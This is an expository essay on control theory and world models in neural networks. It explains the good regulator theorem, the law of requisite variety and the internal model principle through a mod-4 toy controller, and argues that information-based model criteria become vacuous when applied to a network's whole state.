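# Why internal-model criteria are vacuous for an entire neural network, and what content survives

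## Regulators, network states and what a model criterion asks

An internal model is something inside a system that stands in for something outside it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) traces one root of the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Control engineers have their own version, as do AI researchers, who usually call it a "world model". According to Quanta Magazine, the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio all regard world models as essential to building AI.

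Determining whether a given system contains such a model is harder than it looks. A system that does its job well often has to carry information about its surroundings, however it works inside. A test that counts any such information as a model is vacuous when applied to competent systems, because they all pass it. The risk is greatest when the candidate model is an entire neural network, because the candidate then includes the data the network has received about its environment.

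### Two controllers for one task

A toy problem shows the difficulty with nothing hidden. A disturbance d steps through the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and then begins again at 0. Nobody knows beforehand where in the cycle it will start. The four starts are equally likely, which makes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. At each step a controller produces a number R, also between 0 and 3, and the outcome is

Z = d + R (mod 4),

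where "mod 4" means keeping only the remainder after division by 4, so that 3 + 1 gives 0. The goal is Z = 0 at every step.

The look-up controller reads d at every step and outputs −d (mod 4). It amounts to a table with four entries, and it keeps nothing from one step to the next. The counter controller takes in d only once, at the start, when its counter c receives that value. From then on c goes up by one at each step, wrapping round from 3 to 0, and the controller outputs −c (mod 4). No further signal reaches it. If the cycle happens to start at 2, the first four steps go like this:

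| Step | Disturbance d | Number in the look-up controller | Counter c | Action R of either controller | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The two controllers produce the same actions and outcomes, and an observer can work out d from the internals of either one. Yet only the counter seems to model the disturbance. If the sensor is disconnected, the look-up controller has no information about the disturbance, while the counter stays in step with the disturbance's cycle. With the sensor connected, though, the look-up controller can cope with a disturbance that skips a value, whereas the counter is wrong from that step onwards.

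Living cells use something close to both designs. *Biophysical clocks face a trade-off between internal and external noise resistance* (Pittayakanchit, Lu and colleagues, 2018) compares the free-running daily clock of one cyanobacterium, *Synechococcus elongatus*, with the "hourglass" clock of a smaller relative, *Prochlorococcus marinus*. In constant light or constant darkness, the free-running clock keeps cycling, while the hourglass decays to a fixed state. Without noise, the two keep time equally well. In simulations, the free-running clock did better when weather made the light signal erratic, and the hourglass did better when the cell had so few copies of the clock proteins that its chemistry became erratic. The parallel with the toy problem is loose, because the hourglass does carry some state over from moment to moment. It takes about half a day to relax, and it needs that slowness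 to distinguish one hour of daylight from another. Some biologists and philosophers use the word "model" even at this level. *Grounding cognition* argues that cyanobacteria, which have no neurons, internally model time in their environment and use this to control their metabolism.

### Regulation, information and structure

A regulator, or controller, is a system whose actions keep some outcome within desired limits despite disturbances. The environment is everything outside the regulator that affects the outcome, including the disturbances. In the toy problem, it is only d. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is best known for its theorem that the simplest of the best regulators act as a function of the state of what they regulate. It also gives the example of a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The variables in the hunter's brain make up the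 regulator, and the good outcomes are those in which the shot hits the bird. The environment includes the wind, the light, the bird's angle of flight and even the hunter's own posture. So whoever describes the situation partly decides where the regulator ends.

Success needs a definition too. It can be defined as a set of good outcomes. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) does this for a thermostat, with a range of 19 °C to 25 °C. Conant and Ashby's proof instead uses the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is, which a good regulator makes as small as possible. A controller can succeed by the second definition and fail by the first. In the toy problem, a controller that outputs 3 − d always holds Z at 3, which is perfectly predictable but the wrong value.

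Starting conditions also matter, because a counter that starts at the wrong value stays wrong. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of joint agent-environment states that lies within the good set and that the pair never leaves once inside. For the counter, that set contains the four of the sixteen combinations in which c = d.

Regulators also differ in how they get information about a disturbance. Conant and Ashby describe a cow with a brain centre that generates heat when the blood cools, so the correction can only begin after the error has occurred. But when cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cause, and its temperature rises without falling first. The look-up controller also detects the cause directly. The counter, after its single reading, detects neither the error nor its cause.

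The whole state of a system is the values of all its variables at one time. For the counter controller, these are the values of c and R. A proper subsystem includes only some of the variables, such as c without R. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives a more realistic example, a regulator that receives data in two rounds and has to keep some information from the first until the second arrives. The stored information is a proper subsystem, and Wentworth reserves the word "model" for it.

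Mutual information puts a number on "carrying information". Written I(X;S), it is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S:

I(X;S) = H(S) − H(S|X),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about S beforehand and H(S|X) is what remains, on average, once X is known. A person who learns only whether d is odd or even has cut four possibilities to two, and so has 1 bit of the available 2. The quantity is silent about how the information got into X and about whether anything makes use of it there.

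A homomorphism instead captures a similarity in how two systems change. It is a map from one system to another that preserves structure, in this case how states follow one another, though it may merge states. Applying the map and then letting the second system take a step must give the same result as letting the first system take a step and then applying the map. Mapping each value of d to "even" or "odd" meets this condition, because even always leads to odd and odd to even. Mapping 0 and 1 to "low" and 2 and 3 to "high" does not, because 0 leads to a low value and 1 leads to a high one, so "low" has no single successor. If the map merges no states and covers every state of the second system, it is an isomorphism, and the two systems have the same pattern of change under different labels.

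### The state of a neural network

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while the network is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. For a network running with fixed weights, the whole state is its input, every internal activation and its output.

The weights are missing from that list because they do not vary with the environment, so they cannot carry information about where the disturbance is now. They can still affect what happens next. In a network that worked like the counter, the activations would hold the current value of c, and the weights would make 2 follow 1 and 3 follow 2. We would therefore look for the environment's present condition in the activations, and for its laws in the weights and the changes they produce in the activations.

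Most networks arrange their activations in layers, each computed from earlier ones. In a plain feedforward network, information passes once from input to output, and no activations carry over to the next input. Such a network can implement the look-up controller, but it can implement the counter only if something feeds its output back in. A recurrent network has built-in memory because some of its activations at one step are used in the computation at the next.

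Li and colleagues split a network's computation into two stages, from the input X to an internal region Z and from Z to the output Y. Z has to be a complete cut, meaning that everything that affects the output passes through it. In a feedforward network, any intermediate layer meets this condition. If the network has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the cut has to come after the addition. In a transformer, Z must include a layer's activations for all the input tokens, because one token's activations alone would leave other paths to the output open.

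### Modelling a state and modelling a rule

The claim that a system models its environment can mean that something in it corresponds to how the environment is now, or that something in it reproduces how the environment changes. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models (2026)* calls the first "state", an internal representation of the current environment, and the second "dynamics", a function that gives the next state from the present state and the action taken. In the toy problem, the state is the present value of d and the dynamics are the rule "add one, mod 4". W. Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats such a rule as a table of what turns into what, with no mention of causes. One of its examples is the alphabet, with each letter turning into the next and Z into A.

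Researchers often want only the weaker claim. Li and colleagues set aside the effects of actions and ask whether a network represents the current state of the world in a nontrivial way. By that standard, the look-up controller is at least a candidate, since the number it has just read always matches d. A model of the rule is stronger because it can predict d before the controller reads it.

A record of a system's states may not show which of the two it has. In the table above, the look-up controller's readings are 2, 3, 0, 1, the same sequence as the counter's, and both follow the rule. But the counter is autonomous, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state, while the look-up controller gets each new value from outside. Thobani illustrates this in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* with a bicycle's suspension spring. The spring's length reflects the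 height of the ground under the wheel, but only while the ground is pressing on it, and nobody could run the spring "offline" to find out what the terrain does next.

The counter's only advantage over the look-up controller is its autonomy. It is no more sophisticated, and an engineer could build it from a table with four entries: 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 0. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves so far, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. Someone who agrees with them may reasonably doubt that the counter has a model either.

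### The four choices in a criterion

Disagreements like this one are hard to resolve without a fixed definition of "model". In 1970, Conant and Ashby went through a series of definitions of isomorphism, found about as many as there are of "model", and remarked that one could apparently assert almost anything, including their own title, and make it true by adjusting the definitions. An internal-model criterion is a test for whether a system contains a model. It becomes definite only once we specify the candidate region, the thing modelled, the permitted maps between them, and any further condition.

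Li and colleagues make all four explicit in their framework, which they apply to a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The region is the network's internal activations. The thing modelled is the writer's sentiment, as judged by human labellers. The only permitted map reads off the value of a single neuron. One neuron tracked sentiment very well, and it also met a further condition, causal use. When the researchers held it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text. Changing any of these choices could have changed the verdict.

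In the toy problem, the choice of candidate region alone can determine whether a controller meets the model criterion. The look-up controller's whole state includes the number it has just read, so searching that state for d will always succeed. If the search covers only what each controller carries over from one step to the next, the look-up controller has nothing to search, while the counter still has c.

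A careless choice of what is modelled can make a criterion just as easy to satisfy. *From Tokens to States (2026)* shows that every language model that writes one token at a time fits a standard definition of a world model, which consists of states, actions and a rule for getting from one state to the next. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the rule is to append the token to the text. The fit is exact, but we learn almost nothing from it, because the same rule holds for any program that writes text from left to right. *OpenWorldLib (2026)* argues more broadly that many tasks formally satisfy the usual equations for a world model without serving the purpose of one.

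If a criterion allows any function to map the region to the thing modelled, that function can do the computation that the modelling system was supposed to do. Researchers who study networks therefore often use only a probe, a simple and often linear function that they train to read a property of the world from the activations. Conant and Ashby's theorem has no such limit, since the regulator's actions need only be some function of the regulated system's state. As Wentworth points out, a regulator that receives the state and copies it to its output would count as a model of the system, however complex that system is.

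Most of the later argument concerns the further condition. It may require causal use, as with the sentiment neuron, or that the information was not already easy to read from the input. It may also require autonomy, as does the internal model principle, a family of results in control theory according to which certain successful controllers must reproduce the dynamics of their disturbances. Autonomy separates the two toy controllers, but causal use does not, since each controller's output depends on the number it holds.

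## Why successful control puts information in the whole state

By 1970, engineers were already modelling air traffic and the movement of money between banks, but only because models seemed likely to help, and another method might have worked better. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that a model is necessary. As a corollary, they argued that a brain that regulates its owner's survival successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

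Later researchers have relied heavily on this conclusion. Thobani points to psychologists who cite the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models, meaning representations good enough to simulate possible futures. He also points to a robotics paper that cites the theorem, along with the internal model principle, as showing that learning an optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions) entails learning a model. The theorem is too weak to support either claim, as its proof shows.

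### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, S is the state of the system to be regulated, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome. The state and the action together determine the outcome by a rule ψ, so Z = ψ(R,S). In the toy problem, S is the disturbance d and ψ is addition mod 4. The states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so it may choose actions at random. It is optimal if no other regulator makes H(Z), the entropy of the outcome, any smaller.

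According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state, so its actions are a deterministic function of that state, R = h(S).

The proof starts from the opposite assumption, that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two different actions that lead to different outcomes. For example, a version of the look-up controller could toss a coin whenever d = 2, outputting 2 on heads, which gives Z = 0, and 1 on tails, which gives Z = 3. For the other values of d it behaves as usual. Z is then 0 with probability 7/8 and 3 with probability 1/8, and H(Z) is about 0.54 bits.

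But shifting probability from the rarer of two outcomes to the more common one always lowers entropy. If the controller outputs 2 every time, H(Z) falls to zero. So the coin-tossing controller was not optimal, and by the same argument, all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. The designer can therefore keep one of those actions for each state and discard the others without affecting Z, which leaves a function from states to actions.

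The last step matters because some optimal regulators choose their outputs at random. Suppose the controller could also output 4, which has the same effect as 0 when we add mod 4. It could then choose randomly between 0 and 4 whenever d = 0, and Z would still be 0 at every step. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such optimal regulators are not models, but conclude that all of them are unnecessarily complex. As Virgo and colleagues observe, this is a weaker claim than the "every" in their title. Thobani also doubts that the deterministic regulator is the simplest in any practical sense, since a device without noise may be harder to build than one with some.

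The proof also assumes that only one distribution of outcomes achieves the minimum entropy. The toy problem breaks this assumption, because Z could be constant at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The gap is harmless, because *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay that extends the result, proves it without the assumption.

The theorem is still useful to a designer because it narrows the search to functions from states to actions. The toy problem has 4⁴ = 256 such functions, and exactly four reduce H(Z) to zero, one for each value Z could be held at.

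### A regulator that copies its input

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". Wentworth's objection about copying applies because their proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, S. If a device responds consistently to its input, its output is a function of that input, so it counts as a model without having to reconstruct anything.

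Copying becomes optimal if we change the toy problem so that the outcome is d − R (mod 4) instead of d + R. The best controller is then a wire from the sensor to the output. It holds Z at 0 without using randomness, and its actions match the disturbance perfectly. By the theorem's standard, no controller could be a better model.

We could make the regulator's job harder by giving it raw data from which S can be calculated, instead of S itself. Wentworth notes that the proof still works. The regulator's actions must still be a function of S. But this only makes the regulator equivalent to one that first calculates S and then acts. It may choose the same actions without calculating S.

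The same is true when the regulator cannot see everything. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten binary digits, of which the regulator sees only five. The original theorem does not cover this case. In the extended version, the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action after any two observations that leave the same probabilities over the system's states. The essay describes all these theorems as behavioural rather than structural: they constrain how the output depends on the input, and any internal arrangement that produces the right dependence will do. (Wentworth's further theorem, about the regulator with two rounds of data, does constrain one part of it.)

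Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward, would call h a policy. The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) makes this point and calls the result "almost trivial". In reinforcement learning, a model usually means something that predicts what will happen next, and a system can have a policy without one.

One kind of isomorphism that Conant and Ashby considered, for "black boxes", ignores internal states and compares only inputs and outputs. They say the version in their theorem is essentially this one, so they did not claim that it describes the inside of the regulator.

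### How much information success requires

The definitions imply a minimum amount of information that a regulator's actions must carry about the system, and the derivation takes only a few lines. The theorem itself does not quantify this information. The derivation is not in the 1970 paper, but it amounts to rearranging the entropy form of an older result, Ashby's law of requisite variety.

It needs one assumption about the environment: for any fixed action, different states lead to different outcomes. The toy problem meets this condition. If R is stuck at 1, for example, the four values of d give four different values of Z. Under this assumption,

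H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) = H(S|R).

The inequality holds because learning the action cannot, on average, make us less certain of the outcome. The equality holds because, once we know the action, we can work out the state from the outcome and the outcome from the state, so we are equally uncertain about both. Since I(R;S) = H(S) − H(S|R), it follows that

I(R;S) ≥ H(S) − H(Z).

If the outcome has fewer bits of uncertainty than the system started with, the regulator's actions must carry at least the difference.

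Now let X be the regulator's whole state. If X determines the action, then anything we could learn about S from the action we could also learn from X, and so

I(X;S) ≥ I(R;S) ≥ H(S) − H(Z).

For a neural network this step is automatic, because its whole state includes its output.

In the toy problem, H(S) is 2 bits. Both controllers hold Z at 0, so H(Z) = 0 and their actions must carry at least 2 bits about d. Since d has only 2 bits of entropy, each controller's actions carry exactly 2 bits about it, and so does its whole state. The table adds three worse controllers for the original problem, in which Z = d + R (mod 4).

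| Controller | Action R | Outcomes for d = 0, 1, 2, 3 | H(Z) in bits | Least possible I(R;S) | Actual I(R;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up or counter | −d (mod 4) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Coarse | 0 if d is 0 or 1, otherwise 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying | d | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The coarse controller leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in the outcome, and its actions carry only the 1 bit that this much control requires. The copying controller does no better, although its actions carry all the information about d. This shows that the information required for good control isn't sufficient for it.

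The calculation changes only slightly if success allows more than one outcome. If Z is always one of m acceptable outcomes, H(Z) is at most log₂ m, so the actions must carry at least H(S) − log₂ m bits. A controller that must keep Z at either 0 or 1 needs at least 1 bit.

The law of requisite variety is more often stated as a count of actions. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that if a regulator responds identically to two different disturbances, it will get two different results. To block the disturbances completely, it needs at least as many possible actions as there are disturbances. The information version is more demanding, because a controller that picked one of four actions at random would have enough variety but carry no information about d.

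The derivation used only the rule ψ and some probabilities. It assumed nothing about how the regulator works, so it applies equally to a table, a counter, a person at a control panel or a neural network with billions of weights. It also applies whether the regulator receives new information at each step, as the look-up controller does, or all of it at the start, as the counter does.

A regulator's actions can carry information about a disturbance it doesn't measure. A room thermostat has no outdoor sensor, but a house loses heat faster on a cold day, so the heating has to run for longer, and somebody who saw only the fuel meter could make a decent guess at the weather outside. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything, and puts it outside the theorem's scope, but its actions carry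 this information even if it does no modelling. Like the heat centre in the cow's brain, the thermostat reacts only once the cold has had an effect. Conant and Ashby note that a regulator that works from errors in this way can never reduce the outcome's entropy to zero, so the inequality requires somewhat less information from it than from a perfect regulator.

### When success needs little or no information

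A successful regulator need not carry information about its environment. Thobani gives the example of a golfer putting a ball into a hole, where S is the position of the hole and R is the angle of the putter, anywhere between 60 and 120 degrees. The ground happens to slope so that the ball always goes in. The simplest regulator is then a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. It is completely successful, and its action is a function of the hole's position because a constant counts as a function, but the angle carries no information about where the hole is.

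This counts as a model by the theorem's standard but carries no information. The controller that chose at random between 0 and 4 does the reverse. It fails the theorem's test because its action is not a function of d, yet anyone who sees either number knows that d = 0, and its actions carry the full 2 bits. Being a function of the system's state is therefore different from carrying information about it.

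The inequality doesn't apply to the golf ball, which violates the assumption that different states lead to different outcomes. Less extreme cases violate it too. Suppose we only care whether d + R is even or odd. Then d = 0 and d = 2 have the same effect, and so do d = 1 and d = 3. The controller needs to know only whether d is odd, which is 1 of the 2 available bits.

We can extend the derivation to cover both cases. Let k be the largest number of states that lead to the same outcome under any one action. Somebody who knows the action and the outcome may now have up to k candidates left for the state, which is at most log₂ k bits of uncertainty. So

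I(R;S) ≥ H(S) − H(Z) − log₂ k.

With k = 1, this is the original inequality. In the odd-or-even problem, k = 2 and perfect control requires 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 bit. On the golf green, k is the number of possible hole positions, so the right-hand side is never more than zero and the inequality doesn't require any information.

The extra term corresponds to what Principia Cybernetica Web calls buffering, the variety that disappears independently of the regulator's choices. The page says that a popular version of the law, which leaves buffering out, "does not hold in general". Its counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, making its random movements more or less frequent. A choice between two actions can carry at most 1 bit at a time, however many dangers there are, but random movement usually gets the bacterium somewhere better anyway.

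One way to deal with these exceptions is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the regulator. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) does this using description lengths instead of probabilities. The description length of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a simple pattern has a short one. If switching the regulator on makes the description of the system's output much shorter, the regulator and the world very likely share information, meaning that a joint description of them is shorter than two separate ones combined. The result does not assume a linear system or any particular design of regulator. If the environment stays within bounds unaided, switching the regulator on makes little difference to the output, so the result does not show that the two share information.

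The toy problem would score very low on this measure. With the controller stuck at 0, the output repeats 0, 1, 2, 3, and a program that prints this cycle is hardly longer than one that prints only zeros. The 2 bits in the earlier calculation came from an observer's uncertainty about where the cycle started. How much information control requires therefore depends on how we measure it as well as on the environment.

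### From the regulator's actions to its whole state

Conant and Ashby's theorem is about a regulator's actions, so it is not the trivial claim about the regulator's whole state that these results might suggest. They introduce R as the set of events in the regulator, such as those in the hunter's brain. But they restate the theorem in terms of the regulator's actions, and the proof only requires R to be whatever combines with S to produce the outcome.

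Their criterion would be hard to meet if we applied it to everything inside a regulator. Suppose the look-up controller also counts the steps it has run since someone switched it on. The same value of d then occurs with many different counts, so the controller's whole state is no longer a function of d, even though its control is as good as before. The whole state still meets the information criterion, because adding the count cannot remove any of the 2 bits it carries about d. Enlarging the candidate region makes it harder for the region's state to be a function of S but easier for it to carry information about S, so an information test is weakest when the candidate is the entire system.

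The published criticisms of the theorem come close to this point without making it. Wentworth's complaint is about copying, and Thobani's is about a definition that lets a constant count as a model. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* calls the result trivial because it follows directly from a known fact, that the probabilities of the outcomes are the smallest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to those outcomes. Li and colleagues worry that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings, and they do not find it immediately useful for neural networks. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a model, in their own sense of the word, but they allow the model to be trivial.

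*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* comes closest to making the whole-state objection. It grants that a regulator "models" the part of the environment it observes, in the "slightly trivial" sense that the regulator takes in information and uses it to choose an action. The paper describes this sense as unsatisfying because the best choice may be the same action every time.

A controller can satisfy an information test on its whole state without controlling anything. The stuck controller in the table always outputs 0, so its actions carry no information about d and it achieves no control. But if its sensor stays connected, its whole state includes the latest reading, which alone carries the full 2 bits.

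## The internal model principle and the charge that every system satisfies it

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns how a regulator responds to the present state of its environment. The internal model principle also concerns the rule by which the environment changes, so it seems to require a model in a stronger sense. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, proved a very general version, in which a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of the outside world it responds to. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restated it using only sets and functions.

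The principle grew out of the practical problem of eliminating a controller's final error, the gap that remains between the outcome and the target. A controller that responds to the error can make the final error small by reacting very strongly. If it also contains a model of whatever generates the target signal, a moderate reaction is enough to bring the final error to exactly zero, even when some of the system's parameters are slightly off. The usual example is the integrator found in many industrial controllers, which adds up past errors. When the target jumps to a new value and stays there, the error eventually vanishes and the integrator holds its last value. The integrator contains a model of the target in the sense that both then follow the same rule, which is to stay constant.

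The disturbance in the toy problem follows the rule "add one", so an integrator alone would always lag behind it. But we can build a self-correcting counter that receives only the outcome Z and updates itself by

next c = c + 1 + Z (mod 4).

Unlike the original counter, this one recovers from a wrong start. Suppose d = 2 and the counter is at 0 instead of 2. It outputs 0, so Z = 2, and its next value is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The disturbance has also moved to 3, so from then on Z is 0 and the counter simply adds one at each step.

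### The formal statement

Wonham divides the world into an environment (the "exosystem"), a controller and a plant (the thing being controlled). A joint state x combines the states of all three. α maps each joint state to the next one, and α_E does the same for the environment alone. γ maps x to the controller's state. K is the set of good joint states, usually those with zero error. In the toy problem we can leave out the plant, so x is a pair (d, c), and K contains the four pairs with c = d.

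The theorem has four assumptions:

- Internal stability: there is a set A containing one joint state for each environment state. It moves in step with the environment, and the system enters A from any starting point and stays there.
- Perfect regulation: every state in A is good, so A lies inside K.
- Error feedback: if two good joint states x and y have the same controller state, their successors do too. In symbols, γ(x) = γ(y) implies γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).
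- Detectability: two different states in A never produce the same endless sequence of controller states.

The error feedback condition looks odd because it makes the controller ignore the environment whenever the error is zero. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of the theorem, accounts for this by tracing the signals in a feedback loop. The controller's only input is the error, so when the error is zero, the controller's present state alone determines its next one.

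From these assumptions, Wonham concludes that the controller has a unique rule of its own, α_C, which gives its next state whenever the system is in K. Let f(e) be the controller state that accompanies environment state e in A. Then

α_C(f(e)) = f(α_E(e)),

and f never merges two environment states. The equation makes f a homomorphism, and since f merges nothing, it is an isomorphism between the environment and the part of the controller's state space that it reaches. So the controller needs at least as many states as the environment.

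To prove that f never merges states, suppose it maps two different environment states to the same controller state. By error feedback, the next controller states would also be the same, and so would all later ones, which contradicts detectability.

Detectability also determines how finely we describe the environment. Suppose we only want Z to be even, and the controller stores only whether d is odd or even. The states d = 0 and d = 2 then produce identical sequences, so detectability fails. Wonham notes that we can drop the condition by keeping only the differences in the environment the controller can observe. This leaves an environment with two states, odd and even, which the controller matches perfectly. *The Internal Model Principle* therefore summarises the theorem as an isomorphism between the two systems at some level of coarse-graining, meaning after we lump some states together.

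This freedom gives us one way to make the principle vacuous. A controller permanently stuck at 0 can't distinguish between the four values of d, so we would have to lump them into one. The controller's single state then matches the environment's single state, and the controller counts as a model of an environment that never changes. The claim that a controller models its environment in this sense is therefore informative only if we know how much of the environment the lumping preserved.

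The model can also cover more than the environment. Each controller state in the correspondence identifies one joint state, so *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes a version in which the controller models the full system, including itself.

### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

In an online discussion of the theorem, one reader complained that it seemed to assume its conclusion. Someone replied that this sounded about right, but that the theorem's defenders think its assumptions hold naturally when a real controller works.

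The complaint is largely correct about the controller's rule. Under the error feedback condition, the controller's next state depends only on its present one, and α_C is just a name for that dependence. Thobani makes the same point, and says the theorem's real content is that the map merges no states. The proof of this takes only a few lines. If we assumed at the start that the map merges no states, very little would be left to prove, because relabelling the states of any system gives a copy with the same dynamics.

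A second result of Wonham's is harder to dismiss in this way because it derives the controller's autonomy from robustness. Suppose the controller's next state could depend on the environment state e, the plant state p and its current state c, and that regulation remains perfect under many changes to the parameters of the environment and the plant. These changes pair the same c with every possible e and every possible p, but never alter what c has to become next. The next controller state therefore depends on c alone.

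Wonham calls this assumption "rich parameter perturbation" and describes it as crucial. It is so demanding that even the toy problem doesn't satisfy it, since a counter at 2 gives Z = 0 only if d is also 2. So the second result answers the charge of circularity only for controllers that succeed under a very wide variety of conditions. Wonham says the principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning and adaptation open.

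### A spring and a look-up table

Thobani objects to the definition of a model in the theorem's conclusion. It requires that a controller have its own transition rule and that its states correspond one-to-one with the environment's. He argues that systems with no model can satisfy this definition, so it cannot be what psychologists and roboticists have in mind when they cite the principle. He does not claim that every system satisfies it.

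Thobani's first example is a bicycle spring. The environment's state is the height of the ground under the front wheel and the upcoming change in that height. The controller's state is the length of the spring and the change in its length. Thobani stipulates that the change in height halves at each step until it falls below 0.1, after which it becomes zero. A rise of 0.8 is therefore followed by rises of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then by level ground, which counts as perfect regulation. Every height gives a different spring length, so the spring's states change in the same pattern as the terrain's. He argues that this correspondence is a by-product of the ground pushing on the spring, and that the spring doesn't use it to predict anything.

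The bicycle example is a little weaker than it looks. The theorem applies to a system that has already reached the good states, and for the bicycle these include only level ground. On level ground, the height and the spring length stay constant, so the spring has no changing environment to reproduce.

The look-up controller from the toy problem avoids this weakness. Let r be the number it has just read. Whatever r is now, its next reading will be the disturbance's next value, d + 1, so the joint state changes by

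(d, r) → (d + 1, d + 1).

For the self-correcting counter, Z = d − c, so its next value is c + 1 + (d − c), which is also d + 1:

(d, c) → (d + 1, d + 1).

The two controllers have the same α, γ and K, and the theorem refers to nothing else. If the self-correcting counter has an internal model by this standard, so does a table that keeps no state between steps.

The earlier observation that autonomy separates the look-up controller from a counter was about causes. It is consistent with Wonham's condition, which is only about whether the controller's next state *can be worked out* from its present one. Once the reading matches d, it can be, because a reading of 2 is always followed by a reading of 3. As *The Internal Model Principle* points out, α combines all the effects the environment and the controller have on each other. Disconnecting a wire would show the difference between the look-up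 controller and a counter, but it would also replace α with another function.

### A rock that keeps time

An obvious fix is to require causal autonomy, meaning that the environment no longer affects the controller during perfect regulation. This excludes the spring and the look-up controller. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle would then have to check whether the brain or robot they are interested in is insulated in this way, which they generally have not done. Thobani also argues that the amended definition would still be too permissive.

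His second example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, beyond the reach of later waves. If it is low, the rock ends up on the seabed. The rock's position therefore permanently records whether the first wave was high or low. The rock also emits radiation in a reliable pattern, so in principle its physical condition shows how much time has passed.

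The rock's position and the time together determine the present wave. If the rock is on the beach, the waves are high at even steps, and if it is on the seabed, they are high at odd steps. We can therefore sort all the rock's states into two groups, one for each kind of wave, and the groups alternate as the waves do. The rock satisfies the definition even though the waves have no further effect on it. Thobani shows that the same construction works for any system with a clock that never repeats a state and a permanent record of how the environment started, as long as the environment follows a fixed rule. He adapts it from a well-known argument about whether a rock implements every computation.

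Thobani argues that, in general, nobody could use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock has infinitely many states and nobody could store a list showing which group each one belongs to. A shorter description would work only if the states in a group had something else in common, which he sees no general reason to expect. In this example they do have something in common, so anyone who can tell the time from the radiation need only check whether the number of steps is odd or even.

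The argument is more convincing if we ask whether the rock uses the correspondence. A version of the toy controller could have two registers, one holding the starting value of d and the other counting steps. If a circuit adds the two numbers and outputs minus the sum, the device cancels the disturbance as well as the counter does. If we remove the circuit, the device is like the rock. Its registers still determine d at every step, but only an outside observer adds them.

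Thobani therefore proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions. The controller must be able to exploit the map between the model and the world, so that the map helps explain why the controller succeeds. He suggests that a model may also need to run to some extent without outside input, though he thinks requiring complete independence would be too strict.

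### What the conditions exclude

The rock satisfies the definition in the theorem's conclusion but not the assumption of internal stability, which requires the system to recover from every possible start. If someone carried the rock from the beach to the seabed, it would be out of step with the waves forever. Two accurate clocks in different cities fail for the same reason. If someone moved the hands of one, the other would not change, so the mismatch would remain.

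The conditions also exclude some successful regulators. Suppose the coarse controller, whose goal is to keep Z at either 0 or 1, stores only whether d is "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3). Its current state alone then doesn't determine its next state, because "low" can be followed by either "low" or "high". The controller always meets its goal, but it lacks the autonomy that the theorem assumes.

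| Controller and goal | Recovers from every start | Next state follows from present state | Sequence of states reveals d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correcting counter, Z = 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look-up, Z = 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original counter, Z = 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coarse, Z = 0 or 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

So not every system satisfies the principle's conditions. The problem is that the conditions oddly put the look-up controller in the same class as the self-correcting counter.

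### A network that keeps receiving input

Thobani lists neural networks among his paper's keywords but makes no argument about them. Still, his examples suggest what happens if the candidate is a whole network, including its input.

Suppose the environment follows a fixed rule, the input is enough to identify its present state e, and the network's whole state is a function g(e) of e alone. Different environment states give different inputs, and therefore different whole states. We can then write a transition rule for the network that reads e off the whole state, moves e one step forward, and applies g again. This rule matches the environment's dynamics exactly. Because the correspondence comes from the input alone, it holds even if the network's weights are random or the network is useless as a controller.

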